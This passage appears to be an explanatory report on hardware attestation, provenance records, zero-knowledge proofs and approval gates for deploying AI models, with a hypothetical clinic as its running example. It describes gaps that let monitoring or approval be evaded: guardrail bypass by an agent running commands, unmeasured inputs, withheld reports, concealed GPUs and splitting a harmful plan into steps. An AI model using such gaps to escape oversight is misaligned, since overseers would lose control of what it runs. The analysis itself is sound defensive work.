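| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Reply to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took the user about 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of the smallest one that could run the agent unprotected. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, and the difference comes mainly from the enclave's need for memory. The relative increase would be much smaller for a service that already rents large machines.

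Jin and colleagues then altered a line of the guardrail's code, bytes of the attestation and the text of responses. The checks caught every change in 210 trials. The design should catch such changes, so the trials mainly show that the code has no obvious mistake.

They warn against presenting the result as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make errors. In their tests, Llama Guard caught 54 percent of unsafe messages, and 41 percent of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81 percent of false answers but failed to recognize 39 percent of true ones. A valid proof can therefore accompany a harmful response that the guardrail missed.

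Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest developer, who can search at leisure for replies it fails to block. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users even though its replies carry a valid proof. The private agent may also be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave, so they suggest restricting it to text instructions that cannot execute.

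The prototype has another gap for anyone who wants to combine this claim with the first one, because the agent's own model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard both ran on outside companies' servers, which the wrapper called over the internet. The attestation shows that the wrapper sent each message to a service offering Llama Guard, but not which weights that service used. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. An approver who doesn't trust them would have to require the filter's model to run in a TEE too, with its own measured weights, and probably on a more expensive machine.

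### Tracing the model to its data and code

A hash identifies a model but doesn't show how it was made. The easiest remedy is a signed list of what went into it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers record the datasets, training code, software versions and settings behind a model, and sign the record together with the hash of the finished file. A second record, for the release, lists the file's format, any code packed inside it, the results of security scans and the permissions it needs.

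A program they call a promotion gate checks these records before letting a file into training or deployment. It allows the file, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. In their example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The model is unsigned and in a format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the file and lists what is missing. If the file then makes unexpected network connections during a trial run in an isolated environment, the gate blocks it.

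The gate is still a proposal without measurements. Tan and colleagues say that scanning can't reliably find a subtle backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a rare input triggers. Their signatures come from ordinary software-signing keys rather than a chip, so a developer can still sign a false list of training data.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the developer's statement with a hardware report by running the training itself inside a TEE. The TEE trains the model and signs the hashes of the data, the model's design, the training settings and the trained model together. Other TEEs can examine the data, test the model or run it, and shared hashes link the records, as in the clinic's case. If the training record shows that dataset d10c produced model 7f3a, the approver can follow the records from the data to the test score and then to the server.

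Some records can describe the data without revealing it. For example, a TEE could sign a statement that 48 percent of the patients in d10c are women. It can't establish that the hospital collected the data lawfully, because that can't be calculated from the file. For such facts, Duddu and colleagues rely on a certificate from an outside body that both sides trust. The certificate identifies the dataset by its hash, which links it to the rest of the chain.

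They built this with Intel's Software Guard Extensions and small models, the largest with 14.7 million weights. According to Asokan, attestation added at most 0.32 percent to training time and 0.35 percent to testing time, again compared with doing the same work inside a TEE without attestation. The hardware couldn't run language models efficiently, so the same research group turned to the TDX and GPU design.

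The training data for larger models may not fit in protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the operator controls. The program reads records in random order, and the operator could alter one just before the program reads it. Hashing the whole dataset beforehand wouldn't catch this, and hashing the records in the order the program reads them would give a different result for every run.

Chantasantitam and colleagues use a *multiset hash*, which doesn't depend on order. The program turns each record into a number as it reads it and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime:

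`dataset hash = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × h(record 3) × ... mod q`

In a toy version with the prime 11, three records hash to 3, 5 and 7. Their product is 105 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the operator swaps the second record for one that hashes to 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The real prime has 2,048 bits. The program also joins each record to its position in the dataset before hashing it, because the order of the records can change what a model learns. Otherwise the operator could supply the right records in a harmful order without changing the product.

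This adds about 2.5 milliseconds per record, whatever the program then does with the record. Training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, took 425 minutes instead of 401. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with new data, took at most 2.3 percent longer for three models of 4 to 8 billion weights. The proportional increase was larger for counting a property of the training data, which took 577 minutes instead of 332, because counting takes so little work. But a developer needs to do that only once per dataset.

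The chain can also break if the hashes are of different types. A dataset's publisher will probably list an ordinary hash, which won't match a multiset hash of the same data. The system therefore offers an extra step that computes both hashes from one copy of the data and signs the pair.

None of this work reaches the scale of a leading model. Llama 4 Maverick has over 3,000 times as many weights as GPT-2, and training it would involve many machines, which Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work. The fine-tuning results are closer to practical use, but they start from a finished model, so the attestations don't cover the original training unless someone attested that too.

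A developer also can't add evidence of a model's origin after training. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that repeating a training run with the same code and data can give different weights, so a second run inside a trusted execution environment wouldn't prove where the first model came from. Their early prototype used a trusted platform module to link fine-tuning data and code to the resulting weights, but they acknowledged that it couldn't detect poisoned data. A record may correctly show that a model was trained on a particular dataset even if that dataset contains examples that plant a backdoor.

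### Zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative

All the evidence so far depends on a chip. A *zero-knowledge proof* uses mathematics instead. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. After running the model, the developer computes a proof that the answer follows from the prompt and the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the machine that ran the model. The drawback is the time needed to compute the proof, as FlashProve's overhead showed.

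People still quote older figures that make proving a model's computation look hopeless. In 2024, an early system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove, which assumes that every token needs the full 803 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) instead divides the time among the 2,048 tokens that one pass covers, which gives 0.39 seconds per token and about 13 minutes for the same answer. Asokan also relies on research from 2024 when he argues that cryptographic methods are inefficient.

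Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times equivalent to about 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion weights. Relative to model size, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. Sable's proofs don't yet hide the weights, so they aren't zero-knowledge. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, and *Sable* reports similar proving times for them, at least for short contexts of 1,024 tokens. Both systems are specialized designs, whereas general-purpose proof systems have an overhead that *Jolt Atlas* (2026) puts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the original computation.

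Even so, the gap with hardware remains wide, and it is widest for training:

| Task | Extra cost with hardware attestation | Cost with cryptographic proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a model | 1.0 to 7.5% less throughput, in NVIDIA's own test | About 72 times the GPU time, for FlashProve |
| Fine-tuning a model | Up to 2.3% more time, on top of the TEE's own cost (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | About 1,000 times an ordinary training step (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*) |

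The rows cover different models and machines, so only the rough size of the gap is informative. The fine-tuning figure comes from the VeriLoRA system, which took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. A fine-tuning run has many such steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds of proving for the largest model tested, which has 13 billion weights, but this covers only one 512-token sample of the training. Committing to that model's weights would take about another half hour at the reported rate.

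Proofs take less computation if the verifier accepts a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small selection of them for checking. On the same model, zkLLM took 388 seconds. The new method is faster because it replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with "separability assumptions" about the models themselves.

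The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes even the more practical industry systems as early-stage infrastructure rather than a replacement for ordinary serving. But approval doesn't always require a proof for every reply. At Sable's rate, proving a test that produced a million tokens would take about four to seven hours, which is practical for a single audit of an important model.

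The auditor would have to reveal its questions to whoever computes the proof, so a developer could save them and train the next model on them. The clinic's patient notes would also be readable on the machine that runs the model. A TEE keeps both the questions and the notes private, provided that the hardware is not compromised.

An approver could combine the methods. Duddu and colleagues designed their verifier so that it could accept zero-knowledge proofs as well as records signed by a chip. A developer might prove the result of a public test mathematically and use hardware evidence for the server. The proof identifies the weights by a commitment and the server identifies them by a hash, so someone would also have to show the approver that both came from the same file.

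## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

The approver can still be wrong about the deployment even if the clinic's server passes every check described so far, with a valid signature, a fresh nonce, and weights that match those the auditor tested. The hash may not cover everything that affects the model's answers. The approved software may be faulty, or the auditor may have tested the model with the wrong questions. Another machine may be running a different model, or the people who hold the server may have interfered with the hardware.

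### Files and settings outside the hash

The most detailed public evidence on missing measurements comes from WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. This encryption also prevents Meta's servers from summarizing the messages with a language model. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which runs the model inside TEEs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The user's phone checks an attestation before sending any messages.

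Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for ways around this protection. Six consultants reviewed it in February 2025 with full access to the source code, and they counted Meta's own engineers among the possible attackers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues and rates eight of them as high severity. By August 2025 Meta had fully fixed 16 issues, including six of the high-severity ones, and partly fixed four more, including the other two. The remaining eight were rated low or informational.

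Two of the high-severity issues arose because the protected virtual machine used unmeasured data from the host. In one case, it read a settings file that the host supplied after the measurement. An insider who changed the file could have run their own code inside the virtual machine, and the phone would still have received a report with all the right hashes. In the other case, the virtual machine used descriptions of its hardware that the host supplied at start-up.

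Meta fixed the problem with the hardware descriptions by putting their expected hash into the measured start-up code, which now rejects any that don't match. The settings file is still unmeasured, but the virtual machine now accepts only a fixed list of settings with short, simple values. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) gives the rule that both fixes follow, which is to measure every input or treat it as hostile. An approver can apply this rule by asking the developer to list everything the virtual machine reads after launch and explain how the machine measures or checks each item.

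The auditors also found that the hash of the model weights and Meta's prompts for the model covered the files' contents but not their names. Someone could rename the files without changing the hash, so that the model used the prompt for short conversations on long ones. The auditors recommend packing the files into one archive and hashing that.

Hess and colleagues say in their summary that Meta resolved this issue, but they mark it unresolved in their detailed list, where they also print Meta's reply. Meta argues that these files can't add unmeasured code and that its internal controls make such a change difficult. This addresses the risk to users' privacy fairly well, but it is a weaker answer for someone approving a model's behaviour, because a different prompt can change the model's answers without any new code.

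A correct measurement also gives no protection if the system ignores the result. Private Processing was supposed to check its model files against a public log before starting. When the auditors altered a file, the check failed and wrote an error message, but the service still started. The virtual machines that ran the model also did not verify the reports from their GPUs. Meta fixed both problems. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, in which engineers deliberately break a component and confirm that the system does not run. An approver could ask for the results of these tests, which would cost much less than a new code review.

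The auditors probably didn't find everything. They had four weeks, didn't attempt physical attacks, and left out AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a second review of the same service, which found 21 vulnerabilities according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Some of these may overlap with the 28. Trail of Bits sees the problems as gaps in implementation rather than fundamental flaws in TEEs, and expects other deployments to repeat them. An approver should therefore be wary of a new system that no outsider has examined.

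### A starting state that later changes

The launch hash covers the contents of the virtual machine's memory at startup. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), these are the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The application, prompts and model load later. Software inside the virtual machine compares each with its expected hash and adds the evidence to the report. The approver therefore relies on the chip for the checking software's hash and on that software for the model's hash.

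That second step fails if an intruder takes over the running machine. Suppose the clinic's server starts correctly on Monday. On Thursday an intruder exploits a fault in the serving program and turns off the safety filter. A report signed on Friday will have a fresh nonce but still contain Monday's launch hash. Z points out that an intruder who controls the kernel can replace programs or change settings after the machine has measured them.

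When Meta asked for comments on a plan to run applications in separate containers, Hess and colleagues warned that an application that broke out of its container could make the attestation software report false container hashes. They recommended that the virtual machine refuse any package whose hash isn't in a public log, so that a malicious package would at least leave a record. Meta's white paper now describes a container design with this check.

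Other remedies limit what an intruder can change and how long the change can last. Meta removes unneeded services and network interfaces from the virtual machine and restarts it regularly. Approved versions of the base software expire after some weeks, and those of the models after some months. If Meta has to withdraw a faulty version sooner, it adds the version to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Each list is valid for 24 hours, so a machine that keeps presenting an old list could pass for up to a day after the withdrawal.

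### What a hash doesn't show about code, tests and models

Suppose the clinic's approved serving program, c41e, copies every patient note to a log that the developer can read. Every report from the server will still be valid, because the server is running exactly the program that the approver accepted. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists such logging among the things NVIDIA's protections don't cover, along with vulnerable serving code and a malicious software image from the model's provider. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also makes application developers responsible for securing network connections and storage.

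Data can also leave a TEE without anyone making a mistake. Z notes that if an agent in an enclave calls an outside model, the model's provider can read the prompts. The agents that Jin and colleagues tested made such calls.

The usual remedy is source review, in which someone reads the code to judge whether it does what the developer claims. The reviewer also has to know that this source code produced the program on the server. Building the same source twice often produces slightly different programs, for example because the build tool records the time. In a *reproducible build*, the developer fixes the version of every tool and library and removes such differences, so that anyone who builds the same source gets an identical program.

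If the clinic's reviewer builds the published source and gets c41e, the server is running the code she read. If she gets 9d02, the developer may have added a hidden function, or the build tool may only have recorded a different build time. She can't tell which from the hashes. If the developer can't make the build reproducible, the developer can have an outside build service compile the program and sign a statement linking it to the source, but the reviewer then has to trust that service.

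Meta's system shows how difficult reproducible builds can be. At the time of the audit, Meta's engineers compiled one start-up component by hand and kept it in internal storage. Hess and colleagues concluded that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's other security engineers would be very unlikely to discover. Meta has since automated its builds, started recording where each component comes from, and moved the model to vLLM, an open-source serving program. Outsiders still can't rebuild the complete software image, so the auditors rate this high-severity issue as partly resolved.

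Meta also records the hash of every release in a log run by another company, Cloudflare, and makes the software available to researchers. The auditors applied a standard they call "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to be present as long as someone is likely to find it eventually. This should deter a company that fears exposure, but it is less useful for approval before deployment, because the code may be discovered months after approval. Meta also keeps the weights and system prompts private, so the public can check that it logged a model's hash but can't examine the model.

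The Trail of Bits audit took 12 engineer-weeks, and Meta releases new base software about once a week, so an approver who required a full source review of each version would never catch up. The approver would probably have to review only the changes or assess how the developer makes them. NVIDIA suggests that the parties usually agree on signed files, permitted network connections and logging rules without reading all of each other's code. It accepts that high-assurance deployments may need source review or reproducible builds, especially where the code handles customers' data, as it would on the clinic's server.

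Neither remedy helps the approver judge the test or the model. The clinic's records show that model 7f3a scored 94 on test 90bd. If the test consists of textbook questions, the approver can't infer from the score whether the model will invent a dose when a patient's notes are incomplete. Medical experts have to compare the questions with the work the clinic wants the model to do. Even a well-chosen test covers only a sample of possible prompts, and reviewers can't check the rest by reading the weights as they would source code.

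### Machines that send no report

An attestation report covers one virtual machine. Z explains that the same physical server can start a second one that runs a different model or skips the monitoring. The hardware isolates the two from each other, so the first can't provide evidence about the second.

The clinic can accept this limit because its own software checks the machine that will receive its notes. A regulator who wants to know whether a provider serves *only* approved models needs more evidence, because even a hundred valid reports from the provider's servers don't rule out another server running an unapproved model.

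Z estimates how much computing a small gap could hide. The estimate uses a threshold of 10^24 operations, which comes from a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the operator conceals the use of 1 percent of them:

- 1 percent of 10,000 is 100 GPUs.
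- Together, they perform 100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second.
- Reaching the threshold takes 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

Z rounds this to 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. It assumes that the GPUs always run at full speed, which large training runs don't achieve. The table also gives the times at 40 percent of full speed, chosen here as an illustration:

| Concealed share | GPUs | Days at full speed | Days at 40% of full speed |
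|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,157 | 2,894 |
| 1% | 100 | 116 | 289 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 | 29 |

The number of concealed GPUs matters more than the percentage. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, concealing 1 percent, or 1,000 GPUs, would give the times in the last row. These times matter most for an agreement that limits training. Breaking a rule about which models a provider may serve takes much less computing, since one undeclared server could immediately offer users an unapproved model.

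To close this gap, a regulator needs an inventory of chips and an account of everything each one does. The provider could have every chip on the list attest, but the reports would have to cover the whole machine, not just one virtual machine. Z considers having chips measure their own workload and notes that detailed activity records can leak private information. An inventory also misses any chip the provider never declared, so the regulator would need evidence from outside the hardware, such as a site's electricity use.

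### Who holds the machine

The auditors of WhatsApp's system found that a phone would accept a report from a suitable AMD processor even if the processor was outside Meta's data centres. This was another of the high-severity issues, because researchers have shown that hardware guarantees can fail against someone with physical access to the machine.

The vendors largely acknowledge this limit. NVIDIA treats physical attacks and *side channels* (indirect leaks of information from a working machine) as out of scope. It also excludes attacks by a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. Meta reports that AMD puts some classes of vulnerability, most prominently side channels, out of scope for its protected virtual machines. According to Hess and colleagues, AMD's design also does not defend against advanced physical attacks.

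Meta also says that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt their own memory or the data on the direct links between them. Meta relies partly on the difficulty of reaching this data and is considering newer hardware, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell, that can encrypt the links.

How much these exclusions matter depends on whom the approver is checking. A cloud company that rents a server to the clinic has little to gain from attacking its own hardware, and it can use locked cages and cameras to stop a dishonest employee. But when a regulator checks a developer that owns its data centre, the developer holds the chips, employs the guards and controls the cameras. Z notes that under an international treaty, the holder could be a state with influence over the chipmakers, and anyone able to misuse a manufacturer's keys wouldn't need the chip to forge an attestation.

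The remedies are mostly physical. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta inspect new hardware on arrival, lock it in enclosures with numbered tamper-evident seals, and issue certificates only to machines that pass. Opening an enclosure would cut the power and erase the machine's certificate key. Meta's security staff would do much of this work with outside reviewers. A regulator checking Meta would presumably want its own inspectors to apply the seals.

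Meta has adopted part of the plan. It publishes an identifier for each authorized processor in a public log and looks for unexpected changes in its machines. The log can't show whether someone had already compromised a processor when Meta added it, so the auditors rate this issue as partly resolved too.

Whoever holds a machine can also stop it from reporting. NVIDIA points out that an operator can turn off the power, block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine. A missing report could therefore mean a fault, a refusal or an attempt to hide something.

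### Sorting the claims

The table sorts claims someone might make about the clinic's deployment after a valid report. Claims marked "proved" depend on the standard cryptography being sound.

| Claim | Status | Assumptions, or further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The holder of a certain key signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce | Proved | None beyond the cryptography |
| The test record and the serving record name the same weights | Proved | None beyond the cryptography |
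| A genuine chip produced the report | Proved under stated assumptions | The manufacturer's keys and the chip's own keys are secure |
| The server loaded weights 7f3a and serving code c41e | Proved under stated assumptions | The chip is genuine and sound, and the measuring software is correct |
| Nothing else affects the model's answers | Proved under stated assumptions | The machine measures or strictly checks every other input |
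| The server is still running what it loaded | Proved under stated assumptions | Nobody has taken over the machine since it started |
| Serving code c41e came from the published source | Proved under stated assumptions | Someone reproduced the build, or the build service is honest |
| The serving code is correct and keeps the notes private | Not addressed | Source review and negative testing |
| Test 90bd measures the relevant dangers | Not addressed | Expert review of the test |
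| The model is safe for the clinic to use | Not addressed | Suitable tests and a judgement about the remaining risk |
| The provider runs no other models elsewhere | Not addressed | A chip inventory and evidence from outside the hardware |
| Nobody has physically interfered with the server | Not addressed | Inspection, seals and control over access |

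## How an attestation result becomes a condition of deployment

An approver who knows which claims a valid report supports still has to decide how to use the report. A person can weigh it with other evidence, a rule can require it, or it can count as one vote among several. This choice matters little when reports pass, more when a report fails, and most when no report arrives.

### Information, condition or vote

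| Use of the result | Pass | Fail | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for a human decision | The approver moves on to the test and the remaining risks | The approver asks for an explanation and may still approve | The approver records an open risk and looks for other evidence |
| Required condition | This condition is met, and the others still apply | Refusal | Refusal until a valid report arrives |
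| One vote among several | One approval | One vote against | No approval, and the rule must say in advance how silence affects the count |

Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, advises organizations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Organizations remain free to use the model. This helps when the signature is missing for a harmless reason, such as a publisher that never signs its files, but it also lets a manager facing a launch deadline approve a model that nobody has checked.

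Making attestation a required condition removes that discretion. Deployment must be refused when no report arrives, because the operator can stop the machine from reporting. Otherwise, an operator with an unapproved model would withhold the report.

Withholding a failed hardware report can also change the result of a vote. Suppose an evaluator and a regulator approve the clinic's deployment, the cloud operator votes against it, and the failed report counts as a second vote against. If deployment needs a majority of the votes cast, the two-two tie blocks it. But if the report never arrives, the vote is two to one and the deployment goes ahead. Requiring three approvals out of four prevents this, because a missing report then has the same effect as a failed one.

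A vote is also a poor way to settle which model is running. If the report shows weights 2b08 instead of 7f3a, the evaluator approved a different file, and other votes can't make that approval apply. Matching weights therefore works better as a condition than as a vote. Votes suit questions that informed parties can disagree about, such as whether a chip is secure enough for patient notes.

### Releasing the key to the weights

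Under *key release*, the weights stay encrypted until a machine proves its state, so a machine that fails the check can't use them. The original motive is commercial. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a cloud company's account of its own system, gives the example of a developer that has spent millions of dollars training a model and wants to license it to a customer, who could copy the weights if they arrived unencrypted.

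In September 2026 OPAQUE, another company that runs AI inside TEEs, released an open standard for the same purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* outlines its exchange between the machine and the key service. Combined with Confidential AI's steps and applied to the clinic, the process looks like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the clinic's rented server.
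2. The developer gives the decryption key and a release policy to a key service, which runs in its own TEE.
3. The serving program starts in a protected virtual machine and asks the key service for a single-use challenge.
4. The machine returns signed evidence that covers the challenge, the measurement of the serving program, and a public key for this launch.
5. The key service checks the certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness, and compares the measurement with the policy.
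6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the machine's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
7. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the serving program loads them.

Because the key service encrypts its reply for one launch, an operator who records the reply can't use it on another machine.

The policy has to identify the program as well as the machine. Confidential AI found that two programs on the same server could present the same attestation report, because the report covered only what the server had measured at launch. Either program could have fetched the other's keys. The company had to add an identity for each program, and its system now withholds the key even from the right program if someone starts it with different options.

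NVIDIA divides these jobs among several parties in its reference design:

| Party | What it decides or does | What it must not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Chooses the approved measurements and release conditions | The customer's stored data |
| Customer | Decides which data may enter and what the logs may keep | The unencrypted weights and their keys |
| Platform operator | Runs the servers, network and storage | The weights, their keys and decrypted memory |
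| Key-release authority | Keeps the reference values, applies the policy and audits releases | Control of the servers, by default |

NVIDIA's list includes neither an outside evaluator nor a regulator. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the Weight Custody Manifest "protects the model from the customer". Both designs enforce the developer's conditions, which may have nothing to do with safety. For either design to work as an approval gate, its policy would also have to require a signed approval that lists weights 7f3a and serving code c41e, and the developer would have to be unable to delete that requirement. Whether the developer can delete it depends on who controls the key service.

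Hashing a very large weights file at start-up can take many minutes, so *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) recommends authenticated encryption instead. This adds a check value to the encrypted file, and decryption fails if anyone has altered it. Spina and colleagues consider this protection equivalent to hashing, but for an approver it is equivalent only if someone has confirmed what the developer encrypted. Otherwise the developer could encrypt an untested model with the same key, and decryption would succeed. Spina and colleagues also recommend recording a hash of the file as evidence, and the approver could compare that hash with 7f3a.

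OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest as a developer preview with 91 public tests, arranged in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. All 91 pass, but they use synthetic evidence and made-up certificate authorities, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the key service and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder instead of a real key. The tests can show a programmer whether the code follows the protocol, but they provide no evidence that a particular server will protect a model.

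OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. Those runs would be better evidence, but this is the company's own account, and a developer would still need to test the machine it plans to use. Even after such a test, the key service could accept evidence signed with a key stolen from a chip.

### Tying an approval to one act

A release policy can stay in force for months, and a machine that meets it gets the key every time. But an approver may want to permit only one launch of one version. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a way to do this for risky actions by AI agents, such as prescribing a drug or releasing software. The idea comes from rules for human professionals. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, an interaction check and a valid licence, however good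 the doctor's reasons are.

In this design the agent can plan as it likes, but it doesn't hold the credentials for the risky action. It has to go through a central service called the hub:

1. The agent states what it wants to do. The hub issues a random request number and lists the facts that it needs.
2. The agent gets each fact from a separate *attestor*, a party whose signed statement counts in the decision. The attestor signs the fact together with the request number and an expiry time.
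3. The agent gives the signed facts to the hub, which checks them and applies a fixed policy.
4. If the policy permits the action, the hub carries it out or issues a narrow permission for it. In every other case it refuses.

The hub records each decision in a tamper-evident log. Since the policy is fixed, anyone with the recorded facts can reapply it and should reach the same decision.

The paper's main example is an agent that has finished a new software feature and wants to release it to the live system. Three attestors have to supply facts:

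| Attestor | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Automated test system | The tests pass and exercise at least 80 percent of the code |
| Code-review system | At least two people have approved the change, and no comments are unresolved |
| Security scanner | No vulnerabilities of critical or high severity |

The hub first checks that no statement is missing, that each has a valid signature and the right request number, and that none has expired. It then compares the facts with the policy. In the example, the tests pass and cover 94.2 percent of the code, but if the scanner finds one high-severity vulnerability, the hub still refuses the request, because good test coverage can't make up for a vulnerability. The agent can't substitute last week's clean scan, because that scan has an old request number.

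In the example, the test system signs the request number and its results but not a hash of the software it tested, so the hub has to trust that it tested the right version. This gap would matter for AI. For the clinic's deployment, it would be safer for the auditor to sign "request 52, weights 7f3a, test 90bd, score 94". The verifier could sign a statement with the same request number and the hash of the serving code. The hub could then check that every statement refers to the files about to be deployed.

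Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several other limits. The hub can confirm who signed a fact but not whether it is true, so a compromised attestor or a stolen key defeats the checks that depend on it. A fact can also change after the attestor signs it, for example when someone discovers a vulnerability an hour after the scan. A short expiry time reduces this risk but can't remove it. People still have to decide which actions need approval and write a sensible policy. An agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the policy.

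Collecting the signatures takes time and engineering work, so the design suits rare, serious decisions, such as launching a model, better than routine ones. The hub also signs a receipt for each completed action, and a later policy can require that receipt. An approver could therefore require a completed limited trial before a full launch. A public proof of concept exists, but the paper reports no measurements of delay or resistance to attack.

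### Updates and repeated checks

An approval tied to exact hashes doesn't cover the next update. If the developer fixes a fault in c41e, the repaired program has a new hash and the key service won't release the key to it. An IETF draft, from the standards body behind RFC 9334, warns that when evidence changes, the results or policy may have to change too, which could seriously hinder adoption. A service that updates as often as Meta's would need a new approval about once a week.

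The approver can reduce disruption from an update by adding the new hash to the accepted list before the rollout and removing the old one afterwards. If the approver forgets to remove the old hash, an operator could return to the faulty version. Accepting anything the developer signs is faster, but then the developer approves its own updates. A reasonable compromise might let the developer make small changes to supporting software but require a new test whenever the weights, prompts or safety filter change.

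Approval also has to respond to changes that nobody announces. Spina and colleagues wrote their framework for this purpose. It is a public review draft from May 2026 by MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, and two security companies. Instead of a single check at start-up, they propose checks that continue for as long as the machine runs:

| Layer | What the system checks | Possible results |
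|---|---|---|
| Platform | The chips, their firmware and their protection settings | Pass or fail |
| Image | The software and model files that the machine loads | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | The kernel, newly started programs and network connections | Pass, alert or fail |

If any active layer fails, the whole machine fails, and the relying party must immediately stop trusting it. The relying party can then block the machine's traffic or cut off its access to keys. Alternatively, an alert can notify the people responsible while the machine stays in service, which gives operators time to learn what normal behaviour looks like.

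The runtime checks run every 60 seconds by default. If a machine sends no evidence for twice that long, the system records a failure, so an operator can't avoid one by withholding evidence. After a restart, the machine is no longer trusted until it passes every check again. The relying party can request an extra check at any time, for example after news of an attack.

These rules could expose the intruder who turned off the clinic's safety filter, because an unexpected program or connection could cause the runtime check to fail within about a minute. Spina and colleagues concede that an attacker who stays within the expected pattern of behaviour won't trigger this check, and that basic kernel checks miss some kinds of tampering, and they require operators to disclose such gaps.

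### Revocation and emergency override

Under Spina and colleagues' scheme, a failed check cancels every outstanding statement of compliance for the machine, regardless of expiry date. If a server fails a check in October, for example, a certificate valid until December is cancelled because it is now of little use as evidence of compliance.

Stopping the model takes more than refusing its server's next key request, because the key service can't remove a key that the server already has in memory. Without other controls, the server could keep answering until it restarted. The relying party also has to block traffic to the server, or the approved serving program has to shut down when its permission expires.

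Frequent checks with automatic revocation will sometimes stop a healthy machine. Under the draft, a server with eight GPUs must produce a report for each, and one failure fails the server. A server checked every minute would produce 11,520 GPU reports a day. Suppose, for illustration, that one report in a million fails for a harmless reason. Each server would then stop unnecessarily about once every 87 days, and a company with 1,000 such servers would have about 12 false stops a day.

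A hospital that depends on the model may need a way to keep it running through a false alarm. The draft's rules for combining the layers are fixed, so the hospital would have to put any override in its own rules for acting on the result. The override could easily become the usual way around a failed check. To guard against this, the hospital could apply Salfeld-Nebgen's method and treat the override as a governed action too. For example, the override could require signatures from two named people, expire after a few hours and leave an entry in the log.

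The rules for overriding a failed attestation should also depend on the cause of the failure. Continuing for an hour with an expired certificate, or while the verifier is offline, is a limited risk if the server passed its last check. A report that shows the wrong weights is direct evidence against the deployment, and an override meant for convenience shouldn't cover it.

Someone also needs the power to stop a deployment whose reports all pass, because a model can turn out to be dangerous while running exactly as approved. Fewer signatures should be enough for this, since a mistaken stop is usually easier to reverse than the harm from a dangerous model. The clinic would still need a way to work without the model.

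### Certificates with minimum scores

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate more like an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, which would cover a model in a particular setting for a fixed period, whereas Salfeld-Nebgen's hub approves a single action. The assessment scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on each of five subjects: risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records.

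For high-risk uses, each score must reach the minimum for that country and field, so a strong score on one subject can't make up for a weak one on another. Where safety is critical, the lower end of the score's confidence interval must reach that minimum. If the clinic's model scored 74 for human control, with an interval from 68 to 80, it would pass a minimum of 70 on the score alone but fail the stricter test.

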